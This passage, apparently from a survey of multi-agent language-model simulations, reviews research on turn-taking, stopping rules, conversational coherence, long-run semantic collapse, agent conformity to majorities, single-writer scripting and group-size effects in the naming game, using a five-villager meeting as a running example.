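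A designer who has no neutral agent can change the speaking order between runs. Testing all 120 orders of five villagers would take at least 120 runs, but five runs are enough for each villager to speak first once. If the village repairs the well only when Ines speaks first, the result depends on the speaking order, and the designer should report that.

### Working out who is being addressed

A coordinator that picks speakers from a transcript has to work out whom the last message was meant for and who is likely to respond. In an early test in January 2025, described in *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues had GPT-4o predict the next speaker in discussions between three Japanese speakers. It was right 46.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing between the two people who weren't speaking.

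GPT-4o identified addressees with 80.9% accuracy, but a program that always answered "nobody in particular" would have scored 80.6%, because only 75 of the 387 turns were addressed to a particular person. GPT-4o named a person in 23 turns and was right in nine of them. It recognized a direct question that included someone's name, but missed a question about Nagoya meant for the person who had been about to recommend that city.

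Models did better when Fukuda and colleagues tested them in June 2026 on recorded four-person meetings. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the video, sound and transcript. People performed the same tasks for part of the recordings while watching the video.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whom is the speaker addressing? (accuracy) | 66.6% | 61.4% |
| Will somebody else speak next? (accuracy) | 75.0% | 69.8% |
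| Who will speak next? (F1) | 60.1% | 57.7% |

People were reliably better at the first two tasks. On the third, the difference was small, and Gemini's score rose to 64.8% when it was given only the transcript. The model apparently made little use of the pictures and sound. The people weren't native speakers, and they also had to remember what had been said earlier.

Longer histories explain some of the improvement since 2025, though the two studies also differ in language, model and type of conversation. In the older study, GPT-4o received only five earlier turns. In the newer one, Qwen3-14B, a text-only model, scored 36.9% on predicting the next speaker with no earlier messages and 51.1% with all of them, and its performance improved until it had about 40 messages. A coordinator that reads only the last few messages of a village meeting will therefore be worse at guessing who should speak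 next than one that reads more.

Telling Qwen3-14B where the speaker was looking helped even more, raising its score from 51.1% to 67.7%. People use their eyes to show whom they are addressing. Agents that communicate in text can't do this, but if each message has an addressee field, the coordinator doesn't have to guess whom it is for.

The tests also have limited relevance to simulations because they measure whether a model can predict what people did. People sometimes let the wrong person speak, and a coordinator that imitated them perfectly would too. Predictions were hardest when the speaker changed often and everyone talked about equally, as many designers would want in a simulated meeting.

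### Side conversations

A program that accepts one message at a time rules out side conversations unless the designer provides for them. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGroupChat-V2*, describe a system for solving problems in group chats that lets agents switch between talking to everyone and talking to one other agent. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent writes a message and chooses a target, and the program does the following:

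```
if the target is the whole group:
    record the message
else:
    repeat until the receiver gives no reply or the limit is reached:
        the receiver replies
        sender and receiver swap roles
add the record to the shared environment
```

A single turn in the meeting can therefore contain a whole one-to-one conversation. Karl could use his turn to question Ines about the pump, and the two would talk until one had no more to say. Dora, Felix and Wim would have to wait, so they could not change the subject to the weather before Ines had answered.

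The last line of the procedure lets the other agents see what Karl and Ines wrote to each other, because each agent reads the shared environment before it acts. This is like two people talking across the table while the others listen. To simulate a whisper, the program would have to save the dialogue only in the two agents' histories.

Gu and colleagues didn't test the switch separately, but they varied the size of the group on 100 difficult mathematics problems. When each agent had its own speciality, such as calculation or checking the final answer, average accuracy rose from 32.5% with two agents to 53.5% with five. When all the agents were "math experts", it fell from 34.5% to 31.5%. Each new specialist also brought a new role, so these results don't separate the effect of group size from that of adding a useful role. They do suggest that adding more identical agents to a discussion doesn't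 improve accuracy.

Private subgroups may come to believe different things. In Hildebrandt's example, agents in one thread discuss a procedure on the assumption that a pump is available, while agents in another have established that it isn't. Each thread makes sense on its own. He recommends regular turns in which the subgroups compare their conclusions. No experiment supports this design proposal, but the reasoning is sound. Among the villagers, if Ines tells only Felix about the pump, and Karl, Dora and Wim meet separately, three of the five votes will come from agents who think that only rain is lacking. Requiring each subgroup to report its facts to the full meeting before the vote would at least give Felix a turn to mention the pump.

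### When to stop

A group conversation needs its own stopping rule. Manning and colleagues use two. After every message, the coordinator reads the transcript and decides whether the conversation should continue. The program also ends any conversation that reaches 20 messages, and the agents can see how many are left. They set this limit partly for convenience, because GPT-4 could then handle only 8,192 tokens and each speaker had to read the whole transcript.

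The researchers compare their difficulty to the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no general procedure can solve: determining whether any given program will finish. The comparison is loose, because a limit of 20 messages guarantees that the conversation finishes. The hard part is judging when it has gone on long enough, which depends on what the simulation is for.

Checking after every message can also end a meeting too early. If the villagers speak in a fixed order with Ines last, the coordinator may conclude after four messages blaming the dry summer that the villagers agree, and end the meeting before Ines speaks. A simple remedy is to start checking only after everyone has had a turn.

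Many debate systems stop when all the agents give the same answer. The agents in *Beyond Frameworks* did this when they had no instructor, and took a majority vote if they still disagreed after a set number of rounds. In the tests that *From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports, agents agreed quickly, after 1.4 to 1.8 rounds on average, depending on the subject. But the agreed answers were right in only 68–95% of the cases that stopped early, because agents can persuade each other of a wrong answer. The debates that Xu and colleagues ran produced a majority 99.9% of the time, but about a third of the final answers were wrong. *From Debate to Decision* proposes a stricter rule, under which a debate stops only when a statistical procedure has ruled out all answers but one. This rule settles fewer cases but gets a larger share of them right.

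Agents may also happen to agree in one round and disagree in the next. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes this temporary agreement from agreement that lasts as the agents continue to reason. As a rough check, the program can require all agents to give the same answer for two rounds in a row.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) turns the decision into a statistical test. After each round, a judge model gives the debate a score s between 0 and 1 for how far the agents agree. Let f₁(s) be the probability of that score if the agents have converged, and f₀(s) its probability if they haven't. After R rounds, the program calculates

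Λ_R = ln[f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)] + … + ln[f₁(s_R)/f₀(s_R)].

The debate ends with a consensus if this sum rises above an upper boundary, and without one if it falls below a lower boundary. If neither happens, the debate ends after a maximum number of rounds. For example, suppose a high score is four times as likely when the agents have converged, and the designer sets the upper boundary at ln 19, which corresponds to a ratio of 19 to 1. Two high scores give a ratio of only 16 to 1, so the debate continues. A third raises it to 64 to 1, and the debate ends with a consensus.

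This calculation treats the scores as independent, but each round builds on the one before, so it overstates the evidence from three high scores in a row. Like a vote count, the score also measures agreement rather than truth, so four villagers who have convinced Ines that the pump doesn't matter would easily pass the test.

Longer discussion isn't a reliable safeguard. Gu and colleagues' mathematics groups with five specialists solved 52% of the problems after two rounds, 58% after three and 49% after five. There were only 100 problems, so these differences could be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect further rounds to help.

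When there is no answer to agree on, as in a dinner party or a neighbourhood chat, the program can end the conversation once nobody wants to speak. Hildebrandt recommends a "pass" message for this, which an agent sends when it has considered the conversation and has nothing to add. Passing also helps prevent what he calls echo loops, in which agents keep responding to one another although nothing new has come up. The program should count only explicit passes, because an agent may be silent when its model has timed out, and the others may mistake that silence for agreement.

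## What the pattern does to coherence

A meeting can end at the right moment and still go badly. One villager may contradict himself, another may fall out of character, or all five may keep repeating the same point. Researchers call all of these failures of coherence, but they are different problems and need to be measured differently.

### Four kinds of coherence

*Factual consistency* means that an agent's statements agree with the simulated world and with what the agent said earlier. Researchers usually have a judge model look for contradictions, as Chu and colleagues did for a simulated town.

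*Stable characters* keep their personality, role and opinions unless something in the conversation gives them a reason to change. The probe questions and symptom ratings used to track persona drift in pairs also measure this stability.

*Staying on topic* is the easiest part of coherence to judge by eye. A judge model can count digressions, or a program can compare the words in each message with the subject.

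*Continued variety* means the conversation keeps producing new content. Counting new words is a poor measure because agents can express one idea in many ways, so researchers use embeddings to compare meanings.

A conversation can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. If five villagers spend twenty turns politely blaming the dry summer, they stay on topic and in character, and they may never contradict themselves. Only a measure of variety would reveal a problem. If Felix brings up a new subject every time he speaks, variety is high but the villagers never discuss the well. Measuring variety with embeddings can also mislead, because nonsense has embeddings far from those of sensible text and so looks like a new idea.

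### Mistakes that people make and models don't

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCoEval, a method that counts ten kinds of inconsistent or uncollaborative behaviour. The researchers took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates. For each one, a model received information about the participants, a summary and the previous 30 turns, and wrote the next 30 turns for all the participants. A judge model, o4-mini, counted the ten behaviours in the model's continuation and in the real one.

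The table gives the average number of turns showing each behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call. The last column is for a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on human conversations.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself or one's description | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Factual error | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding someone | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
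| Lengthy content that adds little | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Needless repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Disagreeing despite consensus or evidence | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interrupting | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Leaving the topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Evading a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

The eight behaviours other than lengthy content and repetition totalled about 4.5 per 30 turns for humans and 0.5 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than people and digressed less, but it repeated itself more. GPT-5.1 behaved much the same way, while Claude Opus 4 produced very few of the ten behaviours.

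The counts for rare behaviours are unreliable. Five people also checked 1,080 turns and found only six contradictions on average. Their counts correlated weakly with one another (0.21) and hardly at all with the judge's (0.04). The people and the judge agreed more on repetition, with a correlation of 0.61. The counts also depend on which model is the judge, since GPT-5.1 Instant found 91 repetitions where the people had found about 18 and o4-mini 23.

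Kamoi and colleagues also checked whether the ten behaviours depended on the number of participants, using two of their six collections: academic meetings with four to seven people and debates with seven to sixteen. Nearly all the correlations were weaker than 0.3, and with 50 conversations in each collection, such values could easily arise by chance. The exceptions were that people in larger debates contradicted themselves more often (0.40) and left the topic less often (−0.34), but GPT-4.1 reproduced neither tendency.

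All of these conversations had more than two participants, but a separate check covered 25 chats between a person and a chatbot. When GPT-4.1 wrote the person's turns, contradictions fell from 0.52 to zero and repetitions rose from 0.60 to 1.36. The same difference between the model and people therefore appears in pairs, which suggests that it comes mainly from the model rather than from the number of participants.

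In these tests, one model wrote every participant's lines from one shared transcript. Separate agents have separate histories, and some contradict each other because one hasn't read a message that another has. Inconsistencies were common in the private conversations that Chu and colleagues studied. Those agents ran on a much older model, but the result is still a reason not to expect agents that talk in private to be as consistent as GPT-4.1 was in these tests.

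### Can a simulation be too coherent?

Kamoi and colleagues think misunderstandings and evasions matter if the simulation is supposed to represent people. They change the course of a human meeting because somebody has to clear up the confusion or ask again. In one example, the real participants were still working through their subject after 30 turns, whereas GPT-4.1 had covered several topics and closed the meeting. A researcher who used such simulations to predict how long a committee needs would greatly underestimate the time.

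On a scale from 1 to 10, the judge gave consistency scores of 5.2 to the human conversations, 8.2 to GPT-4.1's and 9.8 to Claude Opus 4's. It is easier to lower the models' scores than to make their conversations more human. When the prompt listed the ten behaviours and asked for them as often as they occurred in the preceding conversation, GPT-4.1's score dropped to 1.3. GPT-5.1's dropped to 4.6, close to the human score, but in one of its conversations two researchers kept misreading the same point even after a professor repeatedly corrected them.

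Further training on human conversations brought GPT-4.1's score to 5.3, almost exactly the human score, but it also made the model repeat itself about five times as often as people do. In one stretch, three colleagues spend five turns only agreeing with one another. The overall score doesn't show this, because too much of one fault can offset too little of another.

Matching the human rate of each behaviour would be better, but it still wouldn't be enough. People contradict themselves because they forget, change their minds or hope nobody will notice. The simulation is working if Karl forgets the pump because the designer made him forgetful, but it has failed if he forgets because the program cut Ines's message, even though the transcript may look just as human. Similarly, agents can't really interrupt each other in a program that waits for each message to be complete, so a model can only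 imitate an interruption by writing half a sentence.

How much incoherence a simulation needs depends on its purpose. A study of rumours needs villagers who mishear things, but a test of whether a new voting rule works probably doesn't, and random mistakes would only make its results harder to interpret.

### A thousand rounds with nothing to do

Thirty turns are too few to show whether a conversation keeps producing new content. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let agents talk for 1,000 rounds. Each run had three agents on the same model, with no task, roles or rewards. Their prompt placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". A round worked as follows:

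1. The agents act in random order. Each writes a message, using its recent history and older messages retrieved from memory.
2. A referee model decides whether the message is directed at the others. If so, the program normally sends it to both of them. The agents never see the referee's notes.
3. Each receiver writes a reaction, which the program returns to the speaker.
4. If the message invites the others to a group conversation, those who accept join a temporary channel. Those who decline can still exchange private messages with the agent that invited them.

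The usual sequence is one-to-many followed by many-to-one, with optional group and private conversations. Kong and colleagues don't report results for each of these separately.

They ran five models three times each, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and divided the 15 runs into blocks of ten rounds. With eₜ as the embedding of block t, they measured:

- the distance from the start, 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁);
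- the latest step, 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁);
- the average distance between different runs at the same block;
- the number of different words so far;
- the Vendi score, which measures the variety within a stretch of text.

To calculate the Vendi score, a program splits the text into m pieces and puts the similarities between their embeddings into a matrix. If λ₁, …, λₘ are the matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, the normalized score is

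V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ) / m.

It equals 1/m if all the pieces mean the same and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The conversations moved away from their starting point at first, then slowed and stayed in one region. Over the last 500 rounds, their average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.192. Different runs of the same model also stayed fairly close together. But the agents kept using new words, so a reader who noticed only the vocabulary would have thought the conversation was still developing.

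"Collapse" is a strong word for some of these results. The distance from the start levelled off instead of shrinking, and the Vendi score fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last. The decline was clearer in a separate analysis that grouped words that tend to occur together into topics. The effective number of topics per block dropped from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

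The agents' characters stayed more distinct, at least between models, so an agent can keep a recognizable voice long after it has run out of things to say. A classifier trained on shorter runs could still tell the five models apart. The average probability it gave the correct model was 0.97 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues tested whether people also circle around their starting point. They gave groups of three agents six questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, then compared 20,000 tokens of the agents' conversation with 20,000 tokens of the real comments on each question. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for agents, and the Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for agents.

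The Reddit threads had more contributors, each with their own experiences. Adjusting statistically for the number of contributors reduced the difference in distance from 0.140 to 0.126 and the difference in Vendi scores from 0.313 to 0.225. But many people on AskReddit also answer the original question without reading the other answers, whereas the three agents had to react to each other. This difference in communication pattern may explain some of the extra human variety, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the difference between people and models.

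### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of changes, mostly in runs of 200 rounds:

- *How the model picks words*: more or less randomness, longer messages, and a penalty for resembling recent messages.
- *What the prompt contains*: six alternative prompts, no long-term memory, a more varied selection of memories, and unrelated text every 30 rounds.
- *Which model writes*: three different models together, models with fewer safety restrictions, a model altered internally to agree less, and a model trained to produce variety.
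- *How the agents are organized*: one, five or ten agents instead of three, and the frameworks AutoGen and AgentSociety.

None of the changes tested reliably produced conversations that were both more varied and coherent. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but its messages turned into fragments of words, names and computer code, and the average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Unrelated text diverted the conversation only briefly. The model trained for variety did better on the distance measure because its separate runs moved further apart, but each run ended up repeating its own kind of gibberish.

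Changing the number of agents made little difference either. The table shows the change in average distance from the start compared with three agents.

| Agents | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.049 | −0.004 | −0.071 | −0.061 |
| 5 | −0.037 | +0.084 | −0.075 | −0.049 |
| 10 (30 rounds only) | −0.036 | −0.018 | not tested | −0.020 |

None of these changes was statistically reliable, and neither were those from AutoGen, which lets a group chat choose its speakers more flexibly. But each condition had only two or three runs per model, so a real effect could easily go unnoticed. AutoGen raised Phi-4's distance by 0.20, more than the average distance in the 1,000-round runs, and even this could have been chance. The AgentSociety runs lasted only 20 rounds. It is safest to conclude only that the experiments found no dependable remedy, since organization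 may still have an effect.

### Is the conversation to blame?

The run with one agent matters most for the communication pattern because it involved no interaction. The agent had only its own earlier output to build on, but it still moved away from its starting point and then slowed down, much as the groups did. Interaction therefore doesn't seem to be necessary for the slowing, and may not be its cause.

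Kong and colleagues suspect that the narrowing happens because whatever is already common in a language model's prompt becomes more likely in its next message, which then goes into the next prompt. In a small Llama model, they found that the parts of the network that copy earlier sequences favoured the continuations that had been most common so far. Making that model more willing to disagree reduced a measure of flattery by 58% but didn't prevent the narrowing. They also report that 92% of the words most common at the start were still in use after 200 rounds, compared with 17% of the rarest. This is weaker evidence, because rare words would disappear sooner in any long text.

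The problem was harder to see in groups of agents because they kept using new words for similar content. The lone agent's vocabulary stayed small.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had agents discuss research ideas and turn each discussion into a proposal, then compared more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. They blame the structure of the interaction for the proposals' lack of variety, and report that groups with denser communication agreed too early.

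In their comparison of group sizes, extra agents added little to the variety of ideas but don't appear to have reduced it. The Vendi score, used here as an effective number of different ideas, rose slightly as groups grew from three to seven agents. Divided by the number of agents, the score fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each discussion produced one proposal however many agents took part, so this ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the Vendi score had not changed.

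The make-up of the group mattered more. Groups of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08 for variety, while groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, although the experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). Groups led by a senior expert were about as uniform as groups without assigned roles, so having a leader can't fully explain the differences. The roles also changed the prompts, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from who talked to whom.

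The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Kong and colleagues followed the content of long, aimless conversations, while Chen and colleagues compared the final products of separate, short conversations. A single model may run out of new content on its own, and a group that has to agree on one proposal may discard some of the variety it started with.

### One opponent or eight

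An agent that meets disagreement can also give up its view without hearing any new argument, which is called *conformity*. This makes characters less stable, although the resulting consensus may look coherent. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in a group has given it.

*Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of a group with a single partner. GPT-4o read the profiles of two candidates for a job as an airline pilot and named the more suitable one. It was then told that others preferred the other candidate, and made its final choice. Facing eight opponents, it switched in 99.9% of 1,135 trials. Facing one, it switched in 40.2% of 1,167. When nobody else was mentioned, it changed its choice about 1% of the time. With eight opponents, it switched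 even when one candidate was so much stronger that it had always chosen that person on its own.

These opponents existed only as a sentence in the prompt. They gave no reasons and couldn't be persuaded. In a live meeting, Ines could mention the pump to the four villagers who blame the weather, and they might change their minds. The experiment measures the pressure on one agent, but a group's final decision also depends on the pressure that agent puts on the others.

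Private talks wouldn't necessarily protect Ines either. If she met four opponents one after another and had a 40.2% chance of giving way each time, she would hold out through all four only 13% of the time. This assumes the meetings are independent and she is defending a preference like GPT-4o's, not a fact.

Facts do seem easier to defend. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested models on reasoning questions that had correct answers, after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer. In 24.4% of cases, GPT-4o abandoned an answer it had got right when working alone, which is far less often than in the hiring task. The weakest model, Qwen2-7B, did so in 95.3% of cases.

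Weng and colleagues found that earlier rounds of discussion matter too. When the six agents had answered correctly in earlier rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer, Llama3-70B abandoned its own correct answer in 33.9% of cases after one earlier round and 44.4% after five. When the six had been wrong in five earlier rounds and then answered correctly, Llama3-70B got wrong 69.9% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. This is closer to distrust than to conformity in the usual sense. Models are also more likely to change their answers as the majority grows, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026).

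Beyond a certain size, more opponents may not add pressure. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested groups of 10 to 40 agents in which 80% privately opposed a policy. The conformity rate stayed between 55% and 65%, with no trend as the groups grew. The rate itself isn't informative, because the prompts told the dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that larger groups had more influence, but describing the group as experts mattered more than its size.

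Newer evidence shows that even meaningless group labels can affect how often models conform. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 models against seven scripted participants who agreed on a wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of cases. The average rose to 16.7% when the prompt put everyone in the same group and fell to 7.6% when the seven belonged to another group. It fell to 4.2% when the groups were simply called "Blue" and "Green". Asking the models to reason before answering halved the original rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

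In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, an ally from the same group as the majority had almost no effect. When the majority shared the model's group and the ally came from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4%. Dividing the village into farmers and shopkeepers may therefore change who listens to Ines, even if the designer meant the labels only as background detail.

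Majorities and allies need at least three participants, so neither can occur within a single private conversation. They also seem to influence models more mechanically than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of models with groups of people and found that a simple rule of following the majority described the models' changes of mind better than the people's. One agent following a majority with a worse position could be enough to erase the group's entire gain from discussion.

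### The missing experiment

No study appears to have changed only the communication pattern and measured coherence. Arlinghaus and colleagues changed the number of opponents but did not include conversation. Kong and colleagues changed the number of agents but kept the same routing and did not test pairs. *Beyond Frameworks* came close by comparing simultaneous, ordered, random and selective talk, but it measured whether the agents reached the right answer, and its agents could all talk to one another.

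The pattern also changes how much the agents read, which makes patterns harder to compare. Suppose the five villagers write four messages each, 20 in total. In a meeting, every villager reads the others' 16 messages. If each of the ten pairs exchanges two messages instead, every villager reads only four. For each villager to read 16, the pairs would have to write 80 in total. A fair test therefore needs one version in which the total number of messages written is the same for both patterns, and another in which the number each villager reads is the same. If the villagers in the meeting kept their facts consistent but their conversation narrowed sooner in both versions, the pattern would be the likely cause.

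## What the pattern does to the designer's control

Researchers have come closer to fairly comparing the patterns' effects on control than their effects on coherence. One large study changed how the agents were connected while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same, although its agents did office work and programming rather than living in a simulated village. Control consists of meeting constraints, predicting outcomes and tracing errors, and an arrangement that helps with one can make another harder.

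### One writer for the whole conversation

A designer can keep a tight grip on a group conversation by having a single model write all of it, like a playwright. Penzo and colleagues tested how well models do this. They asked four models for debates on controversial subjects, with these constraints:

- There are four to six speakers, with a set number on each side.
- The debate has 15 messages of at most 50 words, and the first one addresses everybody.
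- Every speaker writes at least once, nobody writes to themselves, and no new speaker turns up halfway.
- The output has a fixed format that a program can read.

With one method, the model wrote the whole debate in a single call. With the other, the program called the same model many times. The first calls created the speakers and their positions. The model then repeated two steps, choosing who would write to whom and writing that message, with the conversation so far in its prompt. Each model produced 102,600 debates per method. The table shows how many met all the constraints, though the checking program also accepted debates of other lengths if they averaged at least two messages per speaker.

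| Model | Whole debate at once | Turn by turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| Ministral | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.04% | 19.4% |

These are small models from 2024, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and current models would probably meet such a list far more often.

Llama improved most on the features that the turn-by-turn method settles before anyone speaks. The share of debates with the right number of speakers rose from 30% to 97%, and the share with the right balance of positions from 20% to 97%. Ministral kept to the required format in only 35% of its debates, even turn by turn. The turn-by-turn method gives a model more chances to make a formatting mistake. A debate with five speakers takes about 35 calls, so a model that got the format right in 95% of calls would complete only 17% of debates without a mistake.

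The turn-by-turn method also took four to eight times as long. Since a program can check all these constraints, a designer could instead have the model write whole debates and discard the failures. Llama would need 6.6 attempts on average to produce one acceptable debate, and Qwen 4.9. Producing an acceptable debate turn by turn takes as much time as 6 to 12 of these attempts for Llama and 5 to 10 for Qwen, so discarding failures is about as fast or faster for these two models. It is impractical for OLMo 2, which would need about 2,500 attempts.

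Two people rated 96 of the debates that passed, and neither method scored better overall. Llama's debates were less repetitive when it wrote them turn by turn, but the difference was small for Qwen.

### What the single writer knows

With either method, one model receives every agent's information. If it wrote the village meeting, the prompt for Karl's lines would include what only Ines is supposed to know.

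Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much this matters in conversations between two characters with private goals. They compared three arrangements:

- In *script* mode, one model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
- In *agents* mode, two agents took turns, and each knew only its own character's goals and secrets.
- In *mindreaders* mode, two agents also took turns, but each could read the other's goals and secrets.

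The team ran 450 conversations in each mode with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both very old now. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, and the scores were clearly lower in agents mode than in the other two modes.

Two tasks help explain the difference. In the first, strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Mindreaders did about as well as the single writer, so missing information seems to account for the separate agents' difficulty. The single writer also mentioned the friend suspiciously early, on average 13% of the way into the conversation, compared with 39% for separate agents. In the second task, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. Here mindreaders did worse than the single writer, so knowledge can't be the single writer's only advantage. The single writer ended 94% of these conversations with a deal, compared with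 30% for separate agents, which suggests that a model that writes both sides tends to write an agreement.

Reading the transcripts doesn't reveal the problem, because people found the single writer's dialogues more natural than the agents' long-winded ones. A model trained on such dialogues can also pick up the habit. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer, separate agents running the trained model made deals 93% of the time but hardly improved at finding mutual friends.

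A single writer therefore suits a designer who needs dialogues of a certain shape, for instance to test software that analyses meetings. It is a poor choice for studying whether news of the pump reaches Wim, since the writer knows about the pump from the start. Readers need to know which method a study used, but this can be hard to find out. Zhou and colleagues had to look at the code of the simulated town Generative Agents to learn that its first version had used a single writer. They propose that each study come with a "simulation card", a short form giving details such as its intended use and evaluation methods. They also want studies to report how much the agents could know about each other.

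### Scripts with room to improvise

A designer can also script some parts of a conversation and leave others open. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a tool for this in *DialogLab*. They first interviewed seven people who build conversations between humans and agents. Most had chosen between a full script, which is consistent but dull, and free generation, which is lively but can go off course. Some had tried to combine the two, for example with a scripted teacher and improvising pupils, but had no good way to move between scripted and free parts.

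DialogLab divides a conversation into "snippets". For each one, the designer sets the participants, the topic, the number of turns, who starts, and whether the speakers tend to agree or disagree. The designer can also allow interruptions, or group participants into parties that speak through a representative. Speakers can either talk freely or raise their hands and wait for a moderator. The snippets run in the order the designer set.

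The village meeting could have three snippets. In the first, Ines reads a scripted announcement about the pump. In the second, all five villagers discuss it freely for 14 turns. In the third, each of them votes. This guarantees that the pump comes up and that the vote takes place by the twentieth turn, but not that anyone takes the pump seriously.

To see how surprises affect a conversation, the designer can add an agent that plays an unpredictable person, who can change the subject, elaborate, ask questions or react emotionally. Fourteen people tried three versions of this agent. They found it most engaging when they could approve or edit its messages (4.5 out of 5), less so when it acted on its own (3.6), and least when it spoke only if addressed (3.2). The differences between versions in how realistic and effective people found them could be due to chance. One participant complained that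 the characters constantly thanked and complimented each other.

These ratings describe users' experience of the tool. Hu and colleagues did not count how often conversations met their specifications or returned to the script after an interruption, so DialogLab's degree of control can't be compared with the percentages for one-pass and turn-by-turn writing.

### Predicting what pairs will agree on

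A simulation can follow all its rules and still end in a way nobody expected. The clearest evidence on whether outcomes can be predicted comes from the naming game, in which randomly paired agents score if they choose the same word.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one agent's behaviour predicts a group's choice, and how this depends on the group's size. The team used four models and 11 pairs of words, most of them socially sensitive. Like Passaro and colleagues in their later work on sparse networks, they ran the game using tables of each model's choices. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, each table covers 1,365 possible memories.

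A model's *individual bias* is its tendency to choose one word when its memory is empty. The group's *collective bias* is how often one word wins when the game is repeated. In groups of 24, the two were related in three ways:

- *Amplified bias*: the agents start with a slight preference, and the group adopts the preferred word much more often than that preference would suggest. This happened with "American" and "Mexican", where "Mexican" was the favourite.
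- *Induced bias*: the agents start out neutral, but the group usually adopts the same word. Groups choosing between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
- *Reversed bias*: the group usually adopts the word that its agents were less likely to choose at first. Llama agents began with a preference for "straight" over "gay", but groups of them settled on "gay".

*ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting such simulations, summarizes the original naming-game experiment's explanation of induced bias: models stick with a word after success and switch after failure, but not equally for both words. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that agents are equally likely to start with "well" or "pump". After a mismatch, an agent that said "well" switches 60% of the time, and one that said "pump" switches 40% of the time. Every mismatch involves one agent of each kind, so "pump"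 gains 0.2 agents per mismatch on average. If this drift is strong enough, "pump" can win even when most agents start with "well", which would be a reversal. Real models respond to all five remembered encounters, not only the latest one.

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide the outcome before the drift has much effect. The table shows how often GPT-4o agents settled on "African" rather than "White".

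| Number of agents | Runs ending with "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. This threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word won. In the Llama example, the winner changed from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more, so a designer who tested only five agents would have expected the wrong word.

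A designer also can't reliably predict how groups of one model will behave from how groups of another do. When choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although the individual models had almost the same initial tendencies.

### Why large groups become predictable

Flint and colleagues explain the thresholds with a mean-field theory, which replaces individual agents with the shares of the population that have each possible memory. Let x_k be the share of agents with memory k. In an extremely large population,

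dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term covers agents that lose memory k when they have a new encounter, and the sum covers agents that acquire it. The equation contains no random draws, so the same start always leads to the same end.

This works for large groups because chance matters less in them. If both words are equally likely at first, the share choosing one of them typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a point in a group of 10,000.

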